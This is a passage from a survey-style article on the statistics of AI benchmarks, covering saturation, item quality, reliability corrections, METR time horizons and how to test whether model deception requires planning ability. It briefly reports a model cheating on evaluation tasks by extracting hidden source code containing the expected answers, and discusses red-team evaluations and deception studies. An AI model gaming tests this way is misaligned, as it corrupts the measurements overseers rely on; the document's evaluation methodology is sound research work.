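The same thing happens across the 60 benchmarks. Only 18 percent stayed in the same category, out of five, when the usual formula was used, 23 percent when the number of items was ignored, and 48 percent when the best model was compared with the third instead of the fifth. Most benchmarks that moved went to a neighbouring category, and the overall order changed little (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92). The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weak support for the claim that half of them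 are saturated. The usual formula lowers the index of every benchmark with a gap between the compared models, so it could only reduce the number counted as saturated, which was 29.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. On a 400-item benchmark where the best model scores 8 percent and the fifth 6 percent, the index is 0.94. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be at a floor.

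### Age, size and answer format

Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but partly because the index's formula includes the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

Saturation was about equally common among the 28 benchmarks with fixed answer options and the 31 with open-ended answers, so letting models write their own answers does not seem to keep a benchmark useful for longer. This comparison provides little evidence about pass/fail scoring, however, because evaluators can also mark open-ended answers as simply right or wrong. Saturation did not clearly differ between public and private benchmarks either, though only four were private.

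Saturation can be good news, since a tie near the top of a sound benchmark may mean that the best models have mastered the task. But researchers still can't use those scores to learn how ability at that task relates to other abilities among the same models.

### Items that no longer separate models

A benchmark's average doesn't show which items still distinguish models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines 567 items from MMLU and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer options. It uses 66 models from before November 2023 for MMLU and 72 models from after June 2024 for MMLU-Pro. In the table, an item's discrimination is the correlation, across models, between the result on that item and the total score on all the other items.

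| Share of models that pass | MMLU items | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 20–40% | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 40–60% | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 60–80% | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 80% or more | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The table leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items, about 2 percent of the total, on which all 72 models had the same result. On each of another 373 items, at least 80 percent of the models passed, but these items still had an average discrimination of 0.50. For comparison, if ability is normally distributed, an item that 90 percent of models pass can have a correlation with ability of at most 0.58. The easy items therefore mainly separate the weakest models from the rest. In a comparison of only the leading models, many more than 22 items would probably be useless.

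The hardest items were the worst at distinguishing between models. A pass rate under 20 percent on MMLU is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many models gave the same wrong answer or that the answer key was wrong.

Items varied widely in discrimination. One MMLU item had a value of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test nearly always did better on it than models that did poorly. Two others had values near zero or below, and some models with high totals did worse on them than models with low totals.

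The average discrimination of all the items in the table is about 0.23 for MMLU and 0.46 for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro was designed to have higher discrimination, but the two groups of models also differed, so the items may not explain the whole difference.

### Unanimous answers and wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items from seven sets of benchmarks, some factual and some asking which of several responses is best. On 1,685 items, or 8 percent, every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these answers were correct, and many of these items were about safety. Land and Bikel had left out models whose results closely matched another model's, so a typical group of leading models would probably agree on more items.

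Land and Bikel also looked for items with wrong answer keys. Stronger models should match the key more often on a sound item, but they may match it less often if the key is wrong, because they are more likely to give the correct answer. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted two curves, one where the chance of matching the key approaches 1 as ability rises and one where it approaches 0, and checked which fitted better.

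The second curve fitted better for 874 items. A language model labelled 81 percent of these as having a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3 percent of the other items. It assigned the labels by combining the assessments of several strong models, so they are not a fully independent check.

Wrong keys, like the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified, matter most near the ceiling, where a model can gain points only by matching them. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to rate responses) matched 78 percent of the keys they had identified as wrong, compared with 38 percent for similar models. They suggest that its training may have included related data or that its developers may have tuned it to the benchmark. Finer scoring against the same wrong keys would not fix these errors.

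### When ties make agreement look stronger

Ceilings usually weaken correlations, but with the wrong formula they can appear to strengthen them. Spearman's rank correlation has a common shortcut:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

This formula assumes there are no ties. If every conversation in a study gets the top rating, they all share the average rank, and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the other set of scores looks like, even though the real correlation is undefined.

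*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme case, comparing automatic scores for emotional-support conversations with self-ratings from 1 to 5. The shortcut gave a Spearman correlation of 0.40, while Kendall's τ, corrected for ties, was 0.15. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling in the self-ratings, but part of it comes from the change of measure, since a Spearman correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a τ of about 0.27 for normally distributed scores without ties.

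### Reliable systems and unreliable models

A benchmark can separate its entries well and still measure the models in them poorly. An entry on an agent leaderboard combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting of a model separately), 13 scaffolds and almost 30,000 runs, all scored pass or fail.

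They used generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that divides error according to its source. For a ranking of models, the reliability is

M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT is the variance that arises because some models suit certain tasks better, and MS is the same for scaffolds. E is the remaining variance, including chance in individual results.

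Suppose M, MT and MS are all 1 and E is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 + 0.50 + 0.033) = 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, because the 0.50 from the scaffolds would remain. Using four scaffolds instead of two, still with 50 tasks, would raise it to 0.78.

If the aim is to rank complete systems, differences between scaffolds no longer count as error, because users get the model and scaffold together. If scaffolds also have a variance of 1, both overall and in how well they suit particular tasks, the system ranking in this example has a reliability of 0.97.

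The published estimates show the same contrast.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
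| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The gain from unlimited tasks is never more than 0.10. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, and adding more would hardly help, because the same models can rank quite differently under its two scaffolds.

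These differences affect observed correlations. If the abilities behind CORE-Bench Hard and Online-Mind2Web had a true correlation of 0.60, the expected observed correlation by Spearman's formula would be 0.58 with the reliabilities for systems and only 0.21 with those for models. Researchers should therefore use the reliabilities that match their claim. A study of whether one ability of a model depends on another is usually about the model, not the scaffold, so it should usually use the reliabilities for models.

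The estimates for models are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, usually a general one and one or two designed for that benchmark. On USACO, only one of the 13 models ran with both scaffolds, so the data provide very little evidence about how scaffolds change the ranking there, and the estimate of 0.38 depends largely on the statistical model's assumptions.

### How much finer scoring could help

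Hardy and colleagues' findings give a rough limit on how much attenuation comes from random error in pass/fail results. On these benchmarks, removing all of that error would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10. Graded scores can reduce the error, but so can adding tasks.

Using more tasks would raise the correlations between benchmarks only slightly. Across the 36 pairs of benchmarks, Kendall's τ between models' scores averaged 0.22, which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.34 if scores are normally distributed. By Spearman's formula, the reliabilities for models in the table would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.45 on average. With unlimited tasks it would be 0.48, so the observed correlation would rise from about 0.34 to 0.36. Dividing 0.34 by 0.45 gives an underlying correlation of about 0.75. This estimate is very rough because the reliabilities are uncertain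 and the benchmarks share a scaffold, but it suggests that scaffolds weaken these correlations far more than random scoring error does.

This limit does not cover information that a pass/fail score discards every time, such as the difference in speed between two programs that always pass. A graded score would keep that information and could increase M.

The limit also leaves out some of the effect of floors, because Hardy and colleagues measured reliability on a log-odds scale. On that scale, the gap between success rates of 1 and 2 percent is about 18 times as large as the gap between 50 and 51 percent. On SciCode, every model scored below 10 percent, yet the reliability for models was 0.81. When the researchers repeated the analysis on ordinary percentages, reliability was lower for benchmarks with many scores near zero, most clearly for SciCode. Leaderboards report percentages, so correlations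 between published scores are probably attenuated more than the figures in the table suggest.

Adjusting for these problems seemed to strengthen correlations with other tests. Hardy and colleagues estimated each model's ability on the log-odds scale, allowing for differences in tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds. They compared the resulting ranking with results on four other agent benchmarks. The average Kendall's τ was 0.79, compared with 0.46 when models were ranked by a simple average of their scores. But the comparisons covered only 6 to 20 models each, and none of the four improvements was statistically conclusive. The adjustment also changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the treatment of pass/fail results.

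Spreading tasks over several benchmarks improves a ranking's reliability more than adding the same number of tasks to one benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that a ranking of models across different kinds of agent work would have a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. They estimate that using about 14 tasks from each of the nine would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost roughly $8,100, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

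### Removing saturated tests before computing correlations

Desai and colleagues found ceilings in 7 percent of their 56 benchmarks, while the survey of 60 benchmarks found 48 percent saturated. Their check for ceilings, described earlier, removed only BoolQ, IMDB (film reviews), CIVICS and the stereotype test from DecodingTrust. The two rates are compatible because the studies compared different models. Desai and colleagues compared the best model with the middle of a group that ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, while the other survey's saturation index compares the best model with the fifth-best.

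They removed four more benchmarks because the required answer format seemed to affect model rankings more than ability did. Their rankings on these four disagreed with those from HELM, an older collection of results, although only three models were available for the comparison. They used the remaining 48 benchmarks to compute the correlations.

This choice makes severe ceilings an unlikely explanation for the weak correlations among safety benchmarks. But the screen doesn't rule out other measurement problems, such as floors. A benchmark passes even if the best model scores 10 percent and most others score zero. Removing saturated benchmarks also makes it impossible to tell from the results how much saturation weakens a correlation. Without such a screen, correlations between published scores should be weaker on average.

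A second analysis suggests that noise doesn't fully explain the weak correlations among safety benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks with pass/fail items, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once assuming that each model has a single ability across both benchmarks and once assuming a separate ability for each benchmark. If both benchmarks measured the same ability with a lot of random error, the single-ability predictions should be at least as accurate, because they draw on more data.

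They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Using separate abilities raised this score by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label, such as reasoning, and by 0.032 for such pairs of safety benchmarks. The increase was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, a relation that random error cannot create.

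Some benchmarks correlated better with tests of a different concept than with tests of their own. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Many BBQ questions give too little information for an answer, so a model can fail through poor reasoning as well as bias. A longer BBQ with finer scores might be more reliable, but it would still have this problem.

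### Separating the scoring rule from everything else

None of these surveys can isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because benchmarks with different rules also differ in their tasks, age, size and quality, and often in the models on their leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard results are all pass/fail, so they include no graded scores for comparison. The saturation survey classified benchmarks by whether answers were fixed or open-ended, not by how many levels the score had.

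Desai and colleagues come closest with a multiple-choice test of refusal. Its ranking of models resembled those from other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those from refusal tests with written answers. But choosing the safest of several responses is a different task from refusing a harmful request, so the difference in rankings could come from the task, the scoring or both.

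## Simulations and tests of statistical repairs for pass/fail data

Researchers often have access only to published pass/fail results and cannot rerun the models with a finer score. In these cases, statistical methods can recover part of a weakened correlation. These methods work best with hundreds of models and fairly reliable tests, but many comparisons of AI models have neither.

### Dividing by an estimated reliability

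The simplest repair is disattenuation, which uses Spearman's formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If two tests correlate at 0.24 and have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.24 ÷ √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.62. If the first reliability is 0.1, the corrected correlation is 0.24 ÷ √(0.1 × 0.5) = 1.07, which is impossible.

With few models, an error of that size in the reliability is likely. Suppose fifteen models take a test twice, and the average of the two runs has a true reliability of 0.5. If scores and errors follow normal distributions, the estimated reliability will fall between about −0.23 and 0.79 in nine studies out of ten. In about one study in ten, it will be below zero, and the correction will then give no meaningful result.

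Li and Ni had this problem with their two measures of how hard training images are for a neural network. They correlated the measures across about 500 images in each of 100 classes and estimated the reliabilities from two training runs. The corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

They also prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite, even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. The square of the corrected correlation is inversely proportional to each estimated reliability. An estimate between 0.01 and 0.02 is about half as likely as one between 0.02 and 0.04, but it makes the square about twice as large. Both ranges therefore add about the same amount to the average square, and so does every further halving towards zero, which makes the average infinite. Estimates close to zero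 become very rare when there are many units or the true reliability is high, so the problem matters mainly for small samples and noisy tests.

Capping the corrected correlation at 1 and −1 makes the error finite but leaves many estimates at those limits. In a simulation with 50 units, a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, the capped correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 without correction.

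Li and Ni's own rule corrects a correlation only if a significance test shows that both reliabilities are above zero. It then divides by the upper end of each reliability's plausible range, so that any error tends to make the correction too small. Otherwise, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says that it is uncorrected. The table shows how the rule performed in the same simulation with different numbers of units.

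| Units | Squared error without correction | Squared error with the rule | Share of runs left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.105 | 0.048 | 12% |

With 500 units, the rule more than halved the error. But in a comparison of AI models, the units are models, and few studies include 500 of them. With 20 models and tests this noisy, the rule would nearly always leave the correlation uncorrected, so the researcher would avoid an absurd estimate but the attenuation would remain. When both reliabilities are 0.8, even the plain correction works well with 50 units, but it multiplies the correlation by only 1.25.

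### Estimating the correlation beneath two cuts

Dividing a correlation by a reliability does not undo the effect of cutting scores into pass and fail. If every model gets the same result on every attempt, the reliability is 1, so a correlation that fell from 0.60 to 0.41 when both scores were cut at their medians stays at 0.41.

Tetrachoric correlation accounts directly for the pass/fail cutoffs. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the correlation between two hidden quantities, one for each test, that jointly follow a normal distribution. A model passes a test if the hidden quantity for that test is above a threshold. The pass rates determine the two thresholds, and the number of models that pass both tests then determines the correlation.

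Suppose 50 of 100 models pass each of two tests and 35 pass both. Then 35 fail both and 30 pass only one. Phi, the ordinary correlation between the pass/fail results, is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The 30 percent that pass only one test correspond to an angle of 54 degrees, by the geometric argument given earlier for median cuts. The tetrachoric correlation is the cosine of that angle, 0.59.

When few models pass a test, a single model can greatly change the estimated tetrachoric correlation. Suppose 50 of 100 models pass a planning test and 5 succeed at a deception task. The estimate is 1 if all 5 also pass the planning test, about 0.38 if 4 do, and about 0.12 if 3 do. If the true correlation were 0.60, all 5 would pass the planning test in about 70 percent of such samples, so the most common estimate would be 1.

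The data also can't show whether the normal assumption is wrong. A table of two pass/fail results contains three independent numbers, and the method fits three (two thresholds and a correlation), so it matches practically any table exactly. As with the correction for a single cut, the assumption can fail if a few models are far ahead of the rest or if a property really has only two values.

The method also does not remove the effect of luck, because it estimates correlations between the quality of attempts rather than the abilities behind them. If attempt quality correlates with ability at 0.60, as in an earlier example, two items that depend on exactly the same ability have a tetrachoric correlation of only 0.36. Removing the effect of luck requires dividing by a reliability, which carries the risks just described.

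Truong and colleagues use tetrachoric correlations for a less demanding purpose, to find faulty questions. They prove that if the average score contains everything a benchmark reveals about a model's ability, no two questions should have a negative tetrachoric correlation. The sign doesn't depend on the normal assumption, since it always matches the sign of phi. Using this and two related statistics, they flagged questions on nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 percent of those flagged. Removing such flaws can change a ranking a great deal, as when a revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

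### Choosing items to suit each model

Adaptive testing keeps pass/fail scoring but chooses items to suit each model's ability. Hofmann and colleagues fitted item response models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. To test a new model, their method estimates its ability from the answers so far, picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability, and repeats. The next item is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one.

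The method was tested on versions of six models saved at different points in training. One measure was the difference between a model's ranks on two benchmarks of the same ability, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande for common sense. Another was how much a model's score fluctuated from one saved version to the next. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
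|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 10 items, the full method halved the rank distance, and more than half of that reduction came from replacing accuracy with estimated ability. With 500 items, the method reduced the rank distance by less than one place. Choosing items adaptively did more to stabilize the scores, and that benefit remained at 500 items. The method is therefore more useful to a researcher who correlates scores from short tests than to one who already has long tests.

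The method also avoids most faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A test of 100 randomly chosen MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and an adaptive one contained 0.01.

Adaptive testing can delay a ceiling if the benchmark still has hard items. During the last 30 percent of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed roughly flat, while its ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. But all items that none of the 102 models used to fit the method had solved receive the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger new model would soon reach those items, and the method would have no basis for choosing among them until someone refitted it with stronger models.

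### Combining answer probabilities with pass/fail records

Some evaluations record the probability a model assigns to the right answer, while others record only whether the model answered correctly. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit one item response model to both. Their fractional-response method counts a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a pass and 0.3 of a failure. Models can then be placed on the same scale whether or not their probabilities are available.

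In simulations with 100 models and 100 items, answer probabilities alone gave the most accurate estimates. Adding pass/fail results for the same models made the estimates less accurate. In another simulation, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 models that had answer probabilities and added other models that had only pass/fail results. The error in the items' estimated difficulty and discrimination rose at first and fell only after they had added many more models.

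More data can make the estimate less accurate here because the method gives every observation the same weight. Suppose one measurement has an error variance of 1 and another has 9. Their plain average has an error variance of (1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 2.5, worse than the good measurement alone. The average doesn't get below 1 until it includes eight of the noisy measurements, when its error variance is 0.90. Weighting each measurement by one over its error variance would reach 0.90 with the good measurement and one noisy one.

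In Takayama and Shimizu's simulation, adding 50 models with answer probabilities to 100 with pass/fail results reduced the uncertainty about the items slightly more than adding another 100 with pass/fail results. The size of such gains depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and Takayama and Shimizu chose that noise level rather than measuring it.

The method also assumes that, on average, a model's answer probability equals its chance of passing. This did not hold in real data. Takayama and Shimizu pooled MMLU answer probabilities for 6,465 models, pass/fail results for 57, and both for 22. For the 22 models with both, ability estimates tended to be higher from pass/fail results than from probabilities. One reason is that a model can pass when its probability for the correct answer is well below 1, as long as no wrong option is more probable. When the researchers converted the probabilities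 to pass/fail results by taking the most probable option, the average scores from the two sources came much closer, which suggests that part of the apparent difference in ability came from the scoring.

Some items remained useless for distinguishing models even with finer data than pass/fail scores. The estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of 270 high-school mathematics questions, although answer probabilities were available for nearly all of the thousands of models.

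### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation nonprofit mentioned earlier, turns pass/fail results into a length of time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

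where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the predicted success rate is 82 percent on one-hour tasks and 40 percent on 24-hour tasks.

This is close to an item response model, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses human time as the difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the models' results. A task that no model passes therefore still has a place on the scale. However, human time may not match what models find hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both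 are tenfold increases.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor would also leave their rank correlations with other tests unchanged.

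The scale became less precise as models reached the longest tasks. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called this set nearly saturated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She writes that it is very hard to tell ability levels apart in this range.

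Near the ceiling, the shape of the curve matters more because few long tasks constrain it. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because, with no failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because of a few machine learning tasks.

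In May 2026, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. In June, METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators detected and scored cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Evaluators cannot settle whether such a run should count as a pass by changing the curve they fit to the results.

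METR's main remedy was to add new tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, well beyond the old limit of 16 hours. But one of the new tests asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, so a score that recorded only usefulness would put every model at the floor. The update concludes that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

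The same problem affects time horizons for tasks that models do without written reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and the usual curve no longer fitted well. The estimated horizon is imprecise, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

The Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general ability, according to Epoch's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It uses the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different ones.

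Epoch AI's *Methodology* predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark with the same kind of curve that item response theory uses for one item:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. The steeper one, ARC-AGI, separates models better near that difficulty but worse near the ceiling. For two models one point below and one point above 145.4, the formula predicts a gap of 4 percentage points on WeirdML and 10 on ARC-AGI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The predicted gap between models at those levels is 2.3 points on WeirdML and 0.7 on ARC-AGI.

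To guard against this, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent. Without such scores, an estimate can be very imprecise. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified version of the index. One estimate for a new model was 161.6, with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. A score of 95 percent on a benchmark instead gave an estimate of 176, with an uncertainty of 4 points.

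The index thus stays useful as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. However, combining many benchmarks hides differences between abilities. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads on a mathematics version of the index, while Claude Fable 5.1 leads on a software engineering version, 167 to 164. A correlation between the general index and success at deception would not show whether deception depends on planning, programming or some other ability that tends to improve with them.

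### Models with identical results

If two models pass and fail exactly the same items, any method that uses only the pass/fail results must give them the same score, however much their abilities differ. Assumptions about the shape of a curve can change that score, but they change it equally for both models.

An item that all models pass, or all fail, cannot show which model is better. Its scores don't vary, so their correlation with any other score is undefined and disattenuation cannot correct it. The tetrachoric method cannot fit a finite threshold to the item either. Adaptive testing can only skip it, and a time horizon or capability index has to separate the models by their results on other tasks.

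Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of the Capabilities Index. Pass/fail scoring against that standard would give all six models zero, so finding out which came closest would require grading the quality of the work or setting easier tasks.

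## Safety evaluations: what zeros and weak correlations say about required abilities

Safety researchers want to know which abilities a model needs before it can deceive its users or attack a computer network. If deception requires planning, developers can worry less about deception by a model that plans badly. Researchers can look for such a link by testing a group of models for both abilities and correlating the results. But with noisy tests and few models, a weak correlation is poor evidence that models can deceive without planning.

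### A strong relation that looks weak

Suppose planning ability and the tendency to deceive have a true correlation of 0.70. The planning test has a reliability of 0.6 before the evaluator applies a pass mark, and only 10 percent of models reach that mark. Half the models deceive, and the evaluator records each model's deception as yes or no.

By Spearman's formula, random error lowers the correlation to 0.70 × √0.6 = 0.54. Scoring both results as pass or fail lowers it again, to about 0.24 if the underlying quantities are normally distributed. Even without random error, these pass rates would limit the correlation to 0.33.

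With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If 2 of the 20 models pass the planning test and 10 deceive, the correlation can't reach that threshold, so the study would miss even a strong relation between planning and deception. The strongest possible evidence for a link would be that both passing models deceive, but that would happen 24 percent of the time if planning and deception were unrelated.

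The table shows how much we would gain from better measurements. The last column gives the approximate number of models needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant result.

| What the evaluator records | Expected correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both quantities graded, without error | 0.70 | 14 |
| Both graded, planning test with a reliability of 0.6 | 0.54 | 25 |
| Both pass/fail, half of the models pass the planning test | 0.36 | 57 |
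| Deception graded, 10 percent pass the planning test | 0.32 | 76 |
| Both pass/fail, 10 percent pass the planning test | 0.24 | 130 |

An evaluator who can change only one thing should lower the pass mark on the planning test, which helps more than grading the deception.

### Requirements and empty cells

A correlation is also a poor test of whether one thing requires another. If deception requires planning, no model that lacks planning ability will deceive. But many models that can plan may be honest, for example because their developers trained them to be. In a table that sorts models by whether they can plan and whether they deceive, the requirement leaves the cell for deceptive models that can't plan empty, but does little to determine how many models fall in each of the other three.

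Suppose that 14 of 20 models can plan and 6 of those 14 deceive. None of the other 6 models deceives, as we would expect if deception requires planning. Yet the correlation between planning and deception is only 0.43, just short of significance, even with no measurement error.

Now suppose the planning test is so harsh that it fails 60 percent of the models that can plan. These are the expected results:

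| | Deceives | Does not deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the planning test | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Fails the planning test | 3.6 | 10.8 |

Three or four of the six deceptive models will typically look like counterexamples, because they deceive but fail the planning test. The chance that all six pass is 0.4⁶, or 0.4 percent. The correlation falls to about 0.17.

These apparent counterexamples are weak evidence against the claim that deception requires planning. If it does, about 3.6 of the six deceptive models should fail the test, compared with 4.3 if the two are unrelated, and the study is too small to detect that difference. An easier test that failed only 10 percent of the models that can plan would separate these cases much better. All six deceptive models would pass in 53 percent of studies if deception requires planning, but in only 4 percent if the two are unrelated. The easier test must still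 fail models that can't plan, because if they pass by guessing, researchers will miss real counterexamples.

Repeated attempts also help when capable models fail through bad luck. With five independent attempts and credit for any success, a miss rate of 60 percent falls to 8 percent. Repetition doesn't help if a model fails every time for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, such as an unfamiliar answer format.

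A requirement that every model meets can't show up in a correlation. A model that couldn't read its instructions would have trouble deceiving anyone in writing, but all current language models can read, so they would all score at the ceiling on a simple reading test.

### What zero successes establish

A model that fails all 20 attempts at a task could still have a success rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5 percent of the time. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would score 0 out of 20 in 36 percent of tests.

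Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses zeros in tests where evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. She compares how likely n zeros in a row would be under two possible rates:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate))^n

The same formula works for failures on a capability test, where a fixed number of failures provides less evidence about success rates when successes are rarer. Twenty failures favour a success rate of 1 percent over one of 10 percent by about 7 to 1. They favour 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only 1.2 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

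These figures assume independent attempts, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. If an evaluator makes four attempts at each of five tasks and ρ = 0.5, the 20 attempts are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and zero successes are consistent with a success rate of up to about 31 percent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and, for exact limits, recommends a statistical model of how attempts cluster within tasks.

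A zero is also hard to interpret unless the test can detect the ability when it is present. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability, as a positive control. In one of her examples, a testing campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. If the campaign succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure would favour "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1.

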